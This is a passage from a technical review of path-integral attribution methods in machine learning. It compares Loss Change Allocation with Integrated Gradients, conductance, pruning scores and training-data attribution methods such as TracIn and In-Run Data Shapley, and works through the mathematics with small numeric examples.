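| LoRA, small | 27.64 | 38.72 | 0.26 million |
| LoRA, large | 29.14 | 38.72 | 1.73 million |
| Feng and colleagues' method | 29.28 | 38.72 | 0.17 million |

The method matches the larger LoRA with a tenth of the added parameters. Storing separate filters for each task prevents forgetting, and LoRA, which also keeps separate weights per task, preserves the first task equally well. The path integral only decides which filters to change. In a smaller test, skipping the layer stage of the selection lowered the score by 0.25 decibels, and skipping the filter stage lowered it by 0.39. The ablations don't include training a random selection of filters, which would show more directly how much the integral contributes.

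The reset experiments are better evidence that the shares can be used to find important filters, though the evidence is weaker when more filters are selected. Resetting the top 1% of filters in the dehazing network lowered quality from 27.5 to 16.1 decibels, close to the 15.6 of the hazy images. Resetting a random 1% also lowered it severely, to 18.8. The selected filters overlap between tasks. By the tenth task in a longer sequence, 88% of them had already been selected for earlier tasks.

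Replacing the training path with a line saves a lot of computation. Feng and colleagues use 50 points and eight mini-batches, or 400 mini-batch gradients per task. Applying Simpson's rule to all 1,000 training steps with the same mini-batches would take about 16,000. However, the shares no longer describe what happened during training.

Feng and colleagues also split the loss on the new task, so their shares identify the parameters behind new learning rather than forgetting. To find the parameters behind forgetting with the same method, one would split the old task's loss along the line from the network before training on the new task to the network after it.

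### Splitting the change by the optimiser's history

One can also ask which part of the optimiser's update caused the forgetting. Ruscio, Nabarro and Thompson (2026), in *A Step Towards Forgetting*, divide each Adam update into two parts, one from earlier gradients, which they call the history, and one from the current gradient. Adam divides both by the same denominator, so each parameter's movement is the sum of a history part and a current part, apart from rounding. Then:

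share of history = Σᵢ (history's part of movement i) × (average slope for i along the step)

The current gradient's share has the same form, and the two shares add up to the change in loss. The two parts of the movement need not be at right angles, unlike the directions in a basis, because the split divides the movement itself.

In 18 runs, they trained three small language models to classify the sentiment of film reviews and then the topics of news articles. They also split the loss on the old task into two parts, "leakage" and "confusion". Leakage is minus the logarithm of the total probability that the model gives to the old task's answer words. Confusion is minus the logarithm of the correct answer's share of that total. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.08 and the only other old answer has 0.02, leakage is −ln 0.1, or 2.30 nats, and confusion is −ln 0.8, or 0.22 nats.

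Leakage rose in all 18 runs, and confusion fell in 16. In three runs of the Pythia model, accuracy on the old task fell to zero, but the model still picked the right answer 63% to 81% of the time when limited to the old answer words. Much of the forgetting therefore happened because the models stopped using the old answers at all.

Ruscio and colleagues added up the first-order shares of leakage over all 128 steps of new training for 13 runs. The table shows the totals for four of these runs, in nats.

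| Model and new answer words | History | Current gradient | Remainder | Change in leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, different from the old | +11.18 | −2.71 | +2.06 | +10.54 |
| Pythia, different from the old | +4.59 | −0.68 | +0.62 | +4.54 |
| SmolLM2, different from the old | +1.86 | −0.20 | +0.21 | +1.88 |
| Pythia, same as the old | +0.67 | −1.13 | +0.60 | +0.14 |

In all 13 runs, history increased leakage and the current gradient reduced it. The remainder, which is mostly the error of the first-order approximation, was always positive, as expected from upward curvature. In the last row, the remainder is large enough to reverse the sign of the prediction.

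The harm came from gradients at least five steps old. Gradients one to four steps old reduced leakage in 12 of the 13 runs. Almost none of the harm came from gradients left over from the old task, so clearing the optimiser's memory between tasks would not remove it. One possible explanation is that momentum carries the weights too far towards the new answers, and the newest gradients, in correcting this, happen to restore some probability to the old answers.

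Models can forget without momentum. In one Pythia run with plain SGD, the old-task loss rose from 0.68 to 3.25 nats. Plain SGD keeps no history of gradients, so the current gradient at each step has to account for the whole rise.

Ruscio and colleagues tested the effect of history directly by resetting it partway through training, keeping the next step the same size. After 32 more steps, the old-task loss was lower on average in all six Adam runs, by 0.13 nats for Pythia and 0.27 for SmolLM2. But the reset also affects how quickly the model learns the new task. When they compared Pythia models at equal loss on the new task, the difference was between +0.004 and −0.026 nats, so most of the benefit for Pythia may come from learning less of the new task.

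### Curvature within a single step

For selected steps, they also computed the full path integral and divided the curvature between the two parts. Write h and c for the history and current parts of the movement, g for the gradient of the old loss at the start, and K for a weighted average of the Hessian along the step, which on a quadratic loss is half the Hessian. Then, leaving out rounding:

change in loss = g·h + g·c + hᵀKh + cᵀKc + 2hᵀKc

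The last term is the interaction between history and the current gradient. On one Pythia step, the old loss rose by 0.139 nats. The first-order terms contributed 0.098, the curvature term for history alone added 0.082, the curvature term for the current gradient alone added 0.013, and the interaction subtracted 0.054.

The starting slope usually mattered more than curvature. In a uniform sample of steps from Pythia and SmolLM2, 19 steps raised the old loss by more than 0.05 nats and passed the numerical checks. The first-order terms dominated in 17 of them. This may not hold for all steps, since 48 of the 252 paths examined in these models, all from Pythia, failed at least one check.

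The first-order approximation can fail badly, as it did on a step by another model, OLMo, in a separate experiment where models learned to associate made-up objects with colours. It predicted that history and the current gradient would both lower the old loss, for a total fall of 0.130 nats, but the loss rose by 0.288. Integrating along the step gave history a share of +0.310 and the current gradient −0.022, so history's share had changed sign. This took 157 points, compared with three for Simpson's rule. Only 4 of the 421 large increases in that experiment involved such a reversal. On another OLMo step, the integration failed its convergence checks even with 1,025 points, although the shares added up to within a millionth of a nat of the measured change.

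## Comparison with attribution to inputs, neurons and weights

The integral behind LCA is better known as a way to explain single predictions. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) used it to split a network's output among its inputs, such as the pixels of an image. They called the method Integrated Gradients.

### Explaining one prediction

Integrated Gradients needs a baseline, which is an input that represents the absence of information. For images this is usually a black image, and for text it is usually a list of zeros in place of each word's embedding. Every input moves along a straight line from its baseline value x′ᵢ to its actual value xᵢ while the network's parameters stay fixed:

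attribution to input i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average slope of the output for xᵢ along the line

This is also the formula for an LCA share in one step. The attributions therefore sum to the output at the actual input minus the output at the baseline.

The gradient at the actual input can miss that input's effect on the output. Suppose the output is 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises until x reaches 1 and is flat after that. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, but its slope at the input is zero. Along the line from the baseline to the input, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average slope is ½ and the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1.

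When there are two inputs, Integrated Gradients has to divide the change in output between them. Suppose the output is the smaller of x₁ and x₂, which are both 0 in the baseline and have actual values of 1 and 3. Along the straight line from the baseline to the actual values, x₂ is always three times x₁, so the output equals x₁. Integrated Gradients therefore attributes the whole change of 1 to x₁ and none to x₂, even though the output would have stayed at 0 if x₂ had stayed at 0.

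The choice of baseline affects the result. With a black baseline, a black pixel gets an attribution of zero even if its darkness identifies the object, because its value is the same in the baseline and the input. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and has an output near zero, but both a black image and an image of random noise can meet these criteria. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) warns that attributions are reliable only with an appropriate baseline.

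The method has helped people find faults in networks. In a model that predicts whether a molecule is active against a target, Sundararajan and colleagues noticed that several atoms had identical attributions despite having different neighbours. They traced this to a flaw in the architecture, which did not fully combine atom and bond features.

### The two methods side by side

| | Integrated Gradients | LCA |
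|---|---|---|
| What moves | Inputs | Parameters |
| What stays fixed | Parameters | Training data |
| Starting point | A baseline that the analyst chooses | The network's initial parameters |
| Path | One straight line | The optimiser's steps |
| What the shares add up to | Change in one output, for one input | Change in the training-set loss |

LCA avoids an invented baseline as well as an invented path, because the network really did start from its initial values. (The methods that integrate along a line between two trained networks fall in between, with real endpoints and an invented path.)

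LCA explains learning, not any particular prediction. For example, a frozen layer has an LCA share of zero even though every prediction passes through it. The same method could split the change in the network's output for a single image, instead of the change in training-set loss, along the training path. The shares would add up to the change in that output since initialisation. They would show how training produced the prediction, but not which pixels it depends on.

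Loss Change Allocation also takes far more computation than Integrated Gradients. Integrated Gradients with 300 points takes 300 gradients on one image, while measuring all 880 training steps of Lan and colleagues' digit classifier with Simpson's rule takes roughly 100 million single-image gradients.

Input attributions are easier to test than LCA shares. One can change the pixels with the largest attributions and run the same network again. Testing a share means retraining, which changes what the other parameters do, as the freezing experiments showed. But even pixel tests are hard to interpret, because the altered image may lower the output simply by being unlike anything in the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues could not find an empirical test that separated this problem from faults in the model and faults in the attribution method, so they argued from axioms.

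### Cost sharing and the uniqueness results

Economists had used the same integral to divide the cost of a project among participants with different demands. The 1974 Aumann–Shapley method raises all the demands proportionally from zero and charges each participant their demand multiplied by the average marginal cost along the way. Integrated Gradients applies this method to a network, with the baseline in place of zero demand.

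The related Shapley value switches the inputs from baseline to actual values one at a time and averages the credit over every possible order. In the example with the smaller of two inputs, whichever input moves last gets all the credit, so each gets ½ on average. The two methods also treat powers differently. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives the example of an output of x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ with a baseline of zero. The Shapley value splits it equally, while Integrated Gradients gives 100/101 to x₁ and 1/101 to x₂. An image with 10,000 inputs also has far too many possible orders to go through, so in practice people sample them.

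The 2017 paper claimed that certain axioms single out Integrated Gradients, and its argument had two steps. First, it held that integrating along a path is the only kind of method with four properties:

- completeness
- a zero attribution for any input that the function ignores
- linearity, meaning that the attributions for a weighted sum of two functions are the same weighted sum of their attributions
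- implementation invariance, meaning that two networks computing the same function get the same attributions

The second step was the claim that the straight line is the only path that treats interchangeable inputs equally. Later papers found counterexamples to both steps, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn explain what the argument is missing.

The first step needs another axiom, non-decreasing positivity. It requires that no attribution be negative if the output never falls as inputs move from the baseline towards their actual values. With this axiom, the method for smooth functions must be an average over monotone paths, on which no input reverses direction. The result extends to ReLU networks under a further condition on where the paths meet the kinks in the network's function.

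The second step fails because the symmetry axiom covers too few cases. It requires equal attributions only when two interchangeable inputs have the same baseline value and the same actual value, so a method can satisfy it while following a straight line in those cases and a curve in all others. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn fix this by also requiring that a change of units, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius, leave the attributions unchanged. This forces the path to have the same shape whatever its endpoints are, and among monotone paths only the straight line then satisfies the symmetry axiom.

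They prove several other uniqueness results from different axioms. One replaces symmetry with proportionality, which requires each input's attribution from a zero baseline to be proportional to its value when the output depends only on the sum of the inputs. That makes sense for investors who contribute money to a common fund, but they admit it is less obviously right for a neural network. They also doubt that any single attribution method is best for every purpose.

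None of these results can justify or rule out LCA, because they concern rules for choosing a path between given endpoints. In LCA, the training path is also given.

### Which axioms hold on a training path

| Property | On a recorded training path |
|---|---|
| The shares add up to the change in loss | Holds, apart from integration error |
| A parameter that the loss ignores gets zero | Holds |
| Linearity | Holds if the path stays the same |
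| A parameter that ends where it started gets zero | Can fail |
| Non-decreasing positivity (with the sign reversed for a falling loss) | Can fail |
| Interchangeable parameters get equal shares | Can fail |
| Networks that compute the same function get equal shares | Can fail |

Linearity makes it possible to split a parameter's share by class or by example. It would not hold if one trained a separate network on each class, because each network would follow its own path.

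The next two properties fail because parameters can reverse direction during training. In the earlier run on the loss a² + ab + b², b received a share of −0.125 even though it ended at its starting value. On a monotone path, b would have stayed fixed and a would have received the whole change.

Non-decreasing positivity fails in the earlier example with the loss 1 − xy, where y overshoots to 2 and returns to 1. When both weights are between 0 and 1, raising either one never increases this loss, but y still gets a share of +1.

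Loss Change Allocation can also give unequal shares to symmetric parameters. Swapping the two weights in Kim's loss (vw)²/2 does not change the loss, but their shares were very unequal when they started at different values. The symmetry axiom does not strictly cover unequal starting values, so it hardly ever applies to real networks. Two hidden units in the same layer are interchangeable if all their weights are swapped, but people deliberately initialise them differently, because units that start out identical would get identical gradients and never learn different things.

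Whether this is a defect depends on the question being asked. Two interchangeable units that followed different paths may really have lowered the loss by different amounts, but their shares don't measure the importance of each unit's position in the architecture.

The last row of the table shows a more fundamental difference. Sundararajan and colleagues want attributions not to depend on parameter values, because training can reach different values that compute the same function. LCA's attributions must depend on the parameters because it splits the change in loss among them.

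### How many points the integral needs

Both methods estimate an average slope from a limited number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues used equally spaced points and found that 20 to 300 usually brought the sum of the attributions to within 5% of the correct total. Their translation model needed 100 to 1,000. They advised users to compare the sum with the actual change in output and to add points if the two didn't match.

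That test can miss large errors. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) showed how to calculate Integrated Gradients exactly for ReLU networks. Such a network is linear between its kinks, so they found every kink along the line and took one gradient in each piece. They then checked the usual estimates, computed with enough points for the total to look right, on three classifiers of small photographs.

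| Classifier | Average error when the total looked right | Pieces along the line | Points for 5% error, left-endpoint rule | Points for 5% error, trapezoid rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 25% | 2,583 | 137 | 92 |
| Medium | 24% | 3,579 | 150 | 92 |
| Large | 45% | 14,065 | 269 | 223 |

The sums were nearly correct because errors in individual attributions cancelled. LCA has the same weakness, but nobody has measured its errors against an exact calculation. The trapezoid rule needed fewer points on average, though it was worse than the simpler rules on some images. (The averages leave out images that needed more than 1,000 points.)

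Placing the points better can also help. Swain and Singhi (2024), in *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation*, noticed that slopes in an image classifier change fastest when the image has about a tenth of its full brightness, which is when it becomes recognisable to the network, so they concentrated the points there. This cut the average error in the total from 71% to 40% with 16 points, but with 128 points the error was about 6.5% either way. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) also reports that its own adaptive placement made little difference to ordinary Integrated Gradients.

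The number of points needed varies a lot between models. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) found 128 sufficient for the image classifier AlexNet. For language models, *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) used 500 for Falcon, Llama and Mistral but 1,000 for Qwen, which converged more slowly. *XU-RS* (2026) used 512 for most of its calculations and 2,048 for the few hardest ones.

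Simpson's rule needs only three points for each LCA step, and Lan and colleagues' totals were still within 0.3%. This is probably because an optimiser step is short and the training-set loss averages over many examples, whereas the line from a black image to a photograph is long and crosses thousands of kinks in the function for a single input. Over a whole run, though, LCA also uses thousands of points.

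One can also design a network to make the integral easy to compute. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the ReLU units in a graph network with quadratic ones, so the output is a polynomial in the inputs. With four such layers the slope has degree at most 15, and eight Gauss–Legendre points integrate it exactly. On five datasets, accuracy was at most one percentage point below the ordinary network's. The same idea would work for LCA in a network with no nonlinear units and a squared-error loss, but not with cross-entropy, which is not a polynomial. With three layers, the squared-error loss is a polynomial of degree six in the weights, so three Gauss–Legendre points per step would give the exact integral.

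*IDGI* (2023) raises a different objection, which applies even when the integral is exact. Part of the movement along each segment does not change the output but still adds positive and negative amounts to individual attributions. The paper treats these amounts as noise and removes them. They resemble the large shares of opposite sign that oscillating parameters build up in LCA, but the case for removing those is weaker because the optimiser actually made the movements.

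### Neurons and layers

Researchers often want to explain a prediction by the signals the network's internal units produce, called activations, instead of by its inputs. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan introduced conductance for this purpose in 2018. Each unit's activation changes as the input moves along its line, and conductance integrates the slope of the output with respect to that activation over the change.

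Among these methods, conductance is the most similar to LCA because the units' activations follow a path that the network determines. Suppose an input x rises from 0 to 1, two units have activations of x and x², and the output is their product. Conductance attributes ⅓ of the change in output to the first unit and ⅔ to the second, while a straight line between the starting and final activations would give each ½. If every signal passes through a given layer, the conductances of that layer's units add up to the full change in output. Adding the conductances of several layers would count the same change several times.

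Activation patching is more direct. It replaces one activation with its value from a run on a different input and measures how the output changes. The separate effects need not add up to the effect of changing all the activations together. If the output is xy and both activations rise from 0 to 1, changing either one alone has no effect, but changing both raises the output by 1. Patching every component separately also takes a lot of computation, so attribution patching estimates each effect as the change in the activation times the slope of the output with respect to it, the same first-order approximation that works so badly in LCA.

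*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) instead averages the slope over several points to find a circuit, a small set of connections that can reproduce the model's behaviour on a task without the rest of the network. With two points the method failed on one of three tasks, but with three or more it found good circuits on all of them. The paper uses five. The scores still didn't match the measured effects of patching. Finding a circuit only requires ranking the most important connections near the top, so it is a much weaker test of the scores than completeness.

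*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) applies a similar method to what a model has learned in an adapter (a small trained add-on). It scales the adapter's contribution from 0 to 1. The loss is the difference between the model's next-word predictions at partial and full strength, so it falls to zero as the scale reaches 1. Each site in the model gets a share of this fall, and the most negative shares mark the most important sites, as in LCA. However, this method scales up the finished adapter evenly, whereas LCA follows the path taken during training.

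The paper's main result, a difference in how similar two sets of attributions are, depended on the number of points used. With one point the difference was 0.06, which could have been chance. It was 0.31 with four points and 0.26 with the seven used in the main analysis.

### Probability by layer

Nguyen (2026), in *IG-Lens*, asks at which layer a language model's next-token prediction settles. The method applies the model's final readout to the hidden state after each layer, skipping the remaining layers. It then integrates the slope of the target token's probability along straight segments from one layer's hidden state to the next. The resulting contributions add up exactly to the final probability minus the probability at a baseline state.

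When a one-billion-parameter Llama model answered that the capital of Vietnam is Hanoi, the hidden state at layer 12 already accounted for 0.96 of the probability of "capital". Layer 16, the last layer, accounted for 0.59 of the probability of "anoi", the second part of "Hanoi".

This method does not need the integral, because by the fundamental theorem of calculus each layer's contribution equals the probability read out at that layer minus the probability at the previous one. Nguyen's default calculation uses these differences directly and needs no gradients, so it is exact with any number of points. In LCA, the corresponding quantity is the ordinary loss curve, which has one number per step. The integral would be useful for splitting each layer's contribution among the dimensions of the hidden state.

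The readout also does not account for how later layers use a hidden state. A layer that stores information essential to the answer but not yet readable would get no credit. Nguyen proposes testing whether removing the layer where a token's probability appears harms the prediction more than removing any other layer, but has not run the test.

### Reward for a whole answer

Explaining why a model solved a maths problem is harder, because whether the answer is correct does not vary smoothly with the activations. In *From Outcome to Representation*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) address this with Integrated Policy Gradient, which borrows from reinforcement learning. They take the slope of each token's log-probability in a sampled answer with respect to the activations, and weight it by how much better than average that answer scored. They average the result while scaling the activations from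 zero to their actual values, then multiply by the change in activation.

In theory, the scores add up to the expected reward with the actual activations minus the expected reward with the activations set to zero. It is doubtful that they do in practice. The version used in the experiments divides rewards by their standard deviation, so the scores are no longer in units of reward. The equality also requires sampling new answers at every point along the line, but Li and colleagues present the method as a way to avoid generating such answers.

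Their interventions provide better evidence. They removed the highest-scoring features from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. These features are combinations of activations that a separate network had extracted. The model's accuracy on a set of maths problems fell from 63.0% to 28.8%, but only to 59.8% when they removed random features instead. On general instructions, removing the selected features did no more harm than removing random ones.

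Amplifying components gave less convincing results. Amplifying selected individual neurons raised the Qwen model's accuracy on the same problems from 63.0% to 65.8%. But on a set of difficult science questions, amplifying selected neurons in a Llama model raised accuracy from 23.2% to 27.3%, slightly less than the 27.8% reached by amplifying random neurons.

Li and colleagues also ranked neurons by the effect of setting groups of them to zero, and compared the top 5% with each attribution method's top 5%. In the Qwen model, the overlap was 31% for their method, 9% for Integrated Gradients and 6% for a random selection. Scoring the whole answer helps, but more than two thirds of the neurons that mattered most by this measure were missing from their method's top 5%.

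### Scores for removing weights

Pruning methods make a network smaller by deleting weights, so they estimate how much the loss would rise if a weight became zero. If the loss has slope g with respect to a weight w, the first-order estimate of the change is −gw. According to *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning* (2023), this estimate is the most common way to measure the effect, and many methods add a second-order term for curvature. *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (2019) scores whole filters by the square of the estimated change, and reports that this agreed better with the measured effect of removal than the signed change did.

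These scores involve the same kind of integral as LCA but a different path. LCA's path runs from a weight's initial value to its final one, while a pruning score's path runs from the final value to zero. An example with three weights that do not interact shows the difference this makes. Each weight adds (w − w*)² to the loss, where w* is its best value, and gradient flow has trained each one fully.

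| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial value | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Final value | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| LCA share | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Rise in loss if removed | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| First-order pruning score | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second-order pruning score | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Karnin's score | 1 | 0 | Undefined |
| Movement pruning score × learning rate | +½ | −½ | 0 |

B looks as important as A under LCA, but deleting B would not change the loss because B is already zero. C looks useless under LCA, although deleting it would raise the loss as much as deleting A. The first-order score is zero for all three because the slopes are zero at the end of training. The second-order score is exact here because the loss is quadratic.

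Karnin's rescaling of the path integral corrects for this difference. *An Overview of Neural Network Compression* (2020) gives a form that in effect multiplies the reduction in loss due to a weight by final value/(final value − initial value). This gives the right answer for A and B but fails for weights that hardly moved. If C had started at 0.9, its score would be 0.1, a tenth of the true increase in loss from removing it.

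Movement pruning, which Sanh, Wolf and Rush proposed in 2020 for adapting pretrained language models to new tasks, scores each weight by adding up −gw over training. Despite its name, it multiplies the gradient g by the weight's current value w, whereas LCA multiplies the gradient by the weight's movement. Suppose two weights both have a gradient of −0.5 and both rise by 0.01, one from 0.01 and the other from 1. Each lowers the loss by 0.005, but the second gets a movement score 100 times as large.

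Under plain gradient descent with learning rate η, each movement Δ equals −ηg, so the total score simplifies to:

movement score = Σ wΔ/η = (final w² − initial w² − ΣΔ²)/(2η)

When the steps are small, the last term is negligible, and the score depends only on how much the squared weight has grown. The loss affects the score only by determining where the weight ends up, so the score does not record which weights lowered the loss. It does suit the method's purpose, which is to keep weights that grow while the model learns the new task and drop those that shrink towards zero.

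Lan and colleagues suggested in 2019 that LCA might be useful for pruning, but there appears to be no published test. Weights B and C give reason to doubt that it would work well on its own. It is most likely to work for weights that interact little with others and start close to zero, so that removing them roughly undoes their training.

None of these studies of inputs, components or pruning compares its scores directly with LCA. A simple experiment would be to delete the same number of weights from copies of one trained network, choosing them by a different score in each copy and at random in another, and measure the rise in loss. This would show whether each weight's contribution during training helps predict which weights matter to the trained network's loss.

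## Comparison with attribution to training examples

Under SGD, a parameter's movement is the sum of contributions from the examples in the mini-batch. The sum of slope times movement that LCA uses can therefore be split by example as well as by parameter. Splitting it by example is a form of data attribution, the study of which training data shaped a model's behaviour.

### One step as a table

With learning rate η and B examples in the mini-batch, each example moves a parameter by −η/B times its own gradient for that parameter. So a step gives a table with one cell for each pair:

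cell for parameter i and example z = −(η/B) × (gradient of z for i) × (average slope for i along the step)

Suppose the training set consists of two examples, with gradients (2, 0) and (−1, 1) for parameters a and b. The full gradient is their average, (0.5, 0.5). At a learning rate of 0.1, example 1 moves a by −0.1, while example 2 moves a by +0.05 and b by −0.05. Ignoring curvature, the cells are:

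| | Example 1 | Example 2 | Parameter's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | −0.05 | +0.025 | −0.025 |
| b | 0 | −0.025 | −0.025 |
| Example's share | −0.05 | 0 | −0.05 |

The two parameters contributed equally, but example 1 accounts for the whole decrease. Example 2 gets zero because its part of the update lowers the loss on example 2 by 0.1 and raises the loss on example 1 by the same amount.

POLCA's per-example curves divide something else. They show whose loss changed, whereas the columns here show whose gradient caused the movement.

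Momentum spreads an example's influence over later steps. With a momentum coefficient of 0.9, a gradient of 2 from one example adds 2 to the running total on the step that uses the example, 1.8 on the next step and 1.62 on the one after. Each of these amounts is multiplied by the slope of the loss at that step, so an example can lower the loss on its own step and raise it on later ones.

Adam causes a harder problem, because every gradient also affects the denominator that scales the update. If one holds the recorded denominator fixed, the movement is still a sum over examples and the table still adds up. But suppose two examples have gradients of 3 and 1 for some weight on Adam's first step. The weight moves by 0.001, and the table credits them with three quarters and one quarter of that movement. Without either example, the weight would still have moved by 0.001, because the denominator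 would have shrunk too. (AdamW also needs an extra column for weight decay, which no example causes.)

### TracIn

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced TracIn, which splits the decrease in loss on one test example among the training examples. The ideal form of TracIn assumes that the optimiser uses one training example per step, and it credits that example with the whole decrease in test loss on that step. An example's score is the sum of these decreases, and the scores of all the examples add up to the total decrease in test loss over training. A positive score means that the example lowered the loss, which is the opposite of LCA's sign convention. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls TracIn the Integrated Gradients of training-sample attribution.

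With mini-batches, several examples cause each change. Pruthi and colleagues saw no obvious way to divide the change exactly among them, so they used the first-order approximation, which is η/B times the dot product of the training example's gradient and the test example's gradient. Averaging the test gradient along the step, as in the cell formula, would make the division exact but would require computing more gradients.

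Either version requires the test example during training, or a replay of the whole run. TracIn's practical form uses saved checkpoints instead:

score = Σ over checkpoints of η × (training example's gradient) · (test example's gradient)

This formula assumes that training uses each example exactly once between checkpoints, at a constant learning rate. It also replaces the gradients from when each example was used with those at the next checkpoint, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns may make the estimates less accurate. The scores therefore only approximately match the fall in test loss. The formula can also give a nonzero score to an example that was never in the training set.

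On a digit classifier, first-order estimates of the change in test loss at each step had a correlation of 0.978 with the measured changes. But the correlation would be the same if every estimate were too large by the same factor, and curvature tends to cause roughly that kind of error.

Their main test was to find wrong labels. They mislabelled 10% of the CIFAR-10 training photographs and ranked all of them by the influence of each photograph on its own loss. The top 20% of the ranking contained over 80% of the mislabelled photographs, compared with under 50% for two earlier methods. That is useful for cleaning data, but it doesn't test whether TracIn can trace one example's effect on another. An example's score for itself is a sum of squared gradient lengths, so the ranking mostly picks out examples with large gradients. (The same self-influence biases the importances in Synaptic Intelligence.)

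### Path kernels

Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, split the model's output for a new input x, instead of a loss. Under gradient flow, the output y changes at the rate

dy/dt = −Σᵢ L′ᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

Here L′ᵢ is the slope of the loss with respect to the model's output on training example i. K is the dot product of the output's gradients at x and xᵢ, so it measures how much a parameter change that raises the output at xᵢ also raises it at x. Integrating over training gives one term per training example, and these terms add up to the total change in the output at x.

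The integral of K over training is called the path kernel. A kernel machine predicts by comparing a new input with stored training examples and adding up the weighted similarities. Domingos concluded that deep networks approximately do the same, and he took this as a reason to doubt that they discover new representations of the data.

The sum is correct for gradient flow, but it only weakly supports that conclusion. In an ordinary kernel machine, a training example's weight is the same for every new input. In Domingos's formula, the weight depends on the new input x, as he points out. The gradients that define the similarity also change during training, so the network is not using a fixed set of features.

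The formula also assumes infinitely small steps. *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (Bell, Geyer and colleagues, 2023) removes this assumption. It holds the training examples' gradients at their values from the start of each step, because those determined the movement, and integrates the new input's gradient along the segment. This is the cell formula's calculation applied to an output. For a digit classifier, the reconstructed predictions missed the model's real ones with one integration point per step but matched them closely with 200. Bell, Geyer and colleagues also made the weights on the training examples independent of x, by treating log-probabilities as the outputs and starting every input from the same prediction. As they note, changing the network's parameters one at a time within each step would reproduce the outputs equally well, so the training examples'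 terms depend on the choice of path, as LCA shares do.

*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) extends the formula to SGD, momentum and Adam. The terms add up to the expected change in output over random mini-batches, with an error proportional to the learning rate. Momentum adds exponentially decaying contributions from earlier gradients, and Adam rescales each parameter's part of the dot product. The proofs require smooth networks, so they apply to ReLU units only away from their kinks.

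Their follow-up, *Second-Order Path Kernel Interpolation Formulas in Machine Learning* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026), adds two corrections proportional to the learning rate. The first depends on the curvature of the loss. The second appears only with mini-batches and combines the curvature of the output with the variance of the gradient noise. This second correction is the counterpart of the noise term that can make a parameter's average share positive.

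### In-Run Data Shapley

The Shapley value is another way to divide a step among the examples in its batch. Computing it for a whole dataset requires retraining the model on many subsets of the data. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by treating each training step separately. For every subset of the batch, the method uses the change in validation loss that would have resulted if the update had used only that subset. An example's value for the step is its effect on this change when examples are added one at a time, averaged over all orders. These values, summed over all steps and examples, equal the change in validation loss over the run.

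The earlier two-example step shows how this works if we replace the validation loss with the training-set loss. Suppose this loss also has a curvature of 4 for each parameter and no interaction between parameters.

| Examples in the update | Change in loss |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| Example 1 only | −0.03 |
| Example 2 only | +0.01 |
| Both | −0.04 |

Example 2 raises the loss by 0.01 if added first and lowers it by 0.01 if added second, so its value, the average over the two orders, is zero. Example 1 lowers the loss by 0.03 if added first and 0.05 if added second, which averages to 0.04. The path integral gives the same values. Both slopes fall from 0.5 to 0.3 during the step, so their average is 0.4 instead of 0.5, and every cell in the original table shrinks by a fifth.

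The two methods always agree when the loss along the update is quadratic, because both split the interaction between two examples equally. Write g for an example's gradient, G for the sum of these gradients over the batch, v and H for the gradient and Hessian of the validation loss, and ε for η/B. Then:

value of the example = −ε g·v + ½ε² gᵀHG

The first term is TracIn's first-order score with the sign reversed. The second is the example's part of the curvature.

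Computing these values is fast because an example's gradient in a fully connected layer is the product of two short lists, the layer's inputs and the errors that backpropagation sends to its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the dot product of two gradients with a million entries each becomes the product of two dot products of length 1,000. With enough memory, Wang and colleagues' first-order version runs about as fast as ordinary training. It also works layer by layer, so its intermediate results could fill a table with a row for each layer and a column for each example.

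On the language model GPT-2, the relative error in the change per step was generally below 10% for the first-order approximation and below 4% for the second-order one. These errors are far smaller than those Lan and colleagues measured in image classifiers, so they may not carry over to other training set-ups. Judging by the attribution values, general text contributes most early in training, and text related to the validation topic contributes most later. By the same values, about 16% of a widely used, already filtered collection of training text was harmful. Removing that text made training converge faster, which is better evidence for the values than the ranking alone. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) points out a practical limit, which is that the validation data must be available before training starts.

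The formula assumes SGD. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, adapted it to Adam by holding the optimiser's stored averages fixed when comparing subsets. Their values correlated above 0.99 with directly computed changes in validation loss, compared with 0.74 for the SGD formula. They also estimated Shapley values by retraining with each optimiser, and the SGD and Adam values had a correlation of only 0.06. They conclude that an example's value depends on the optimiser. That is very likely true, but values from retraining are unstable even with one optimiser, so noise could explain part of the low correlation.

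### What would have happened without the example

All of these sums describe what an example contributed on the path that training took. People often want to know instead how the model would have turned out without the example. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) draws this distinction between most methods, which define influence by changing the training set, and TracIn, which keeps the training set fixed and follows the parameters over time.

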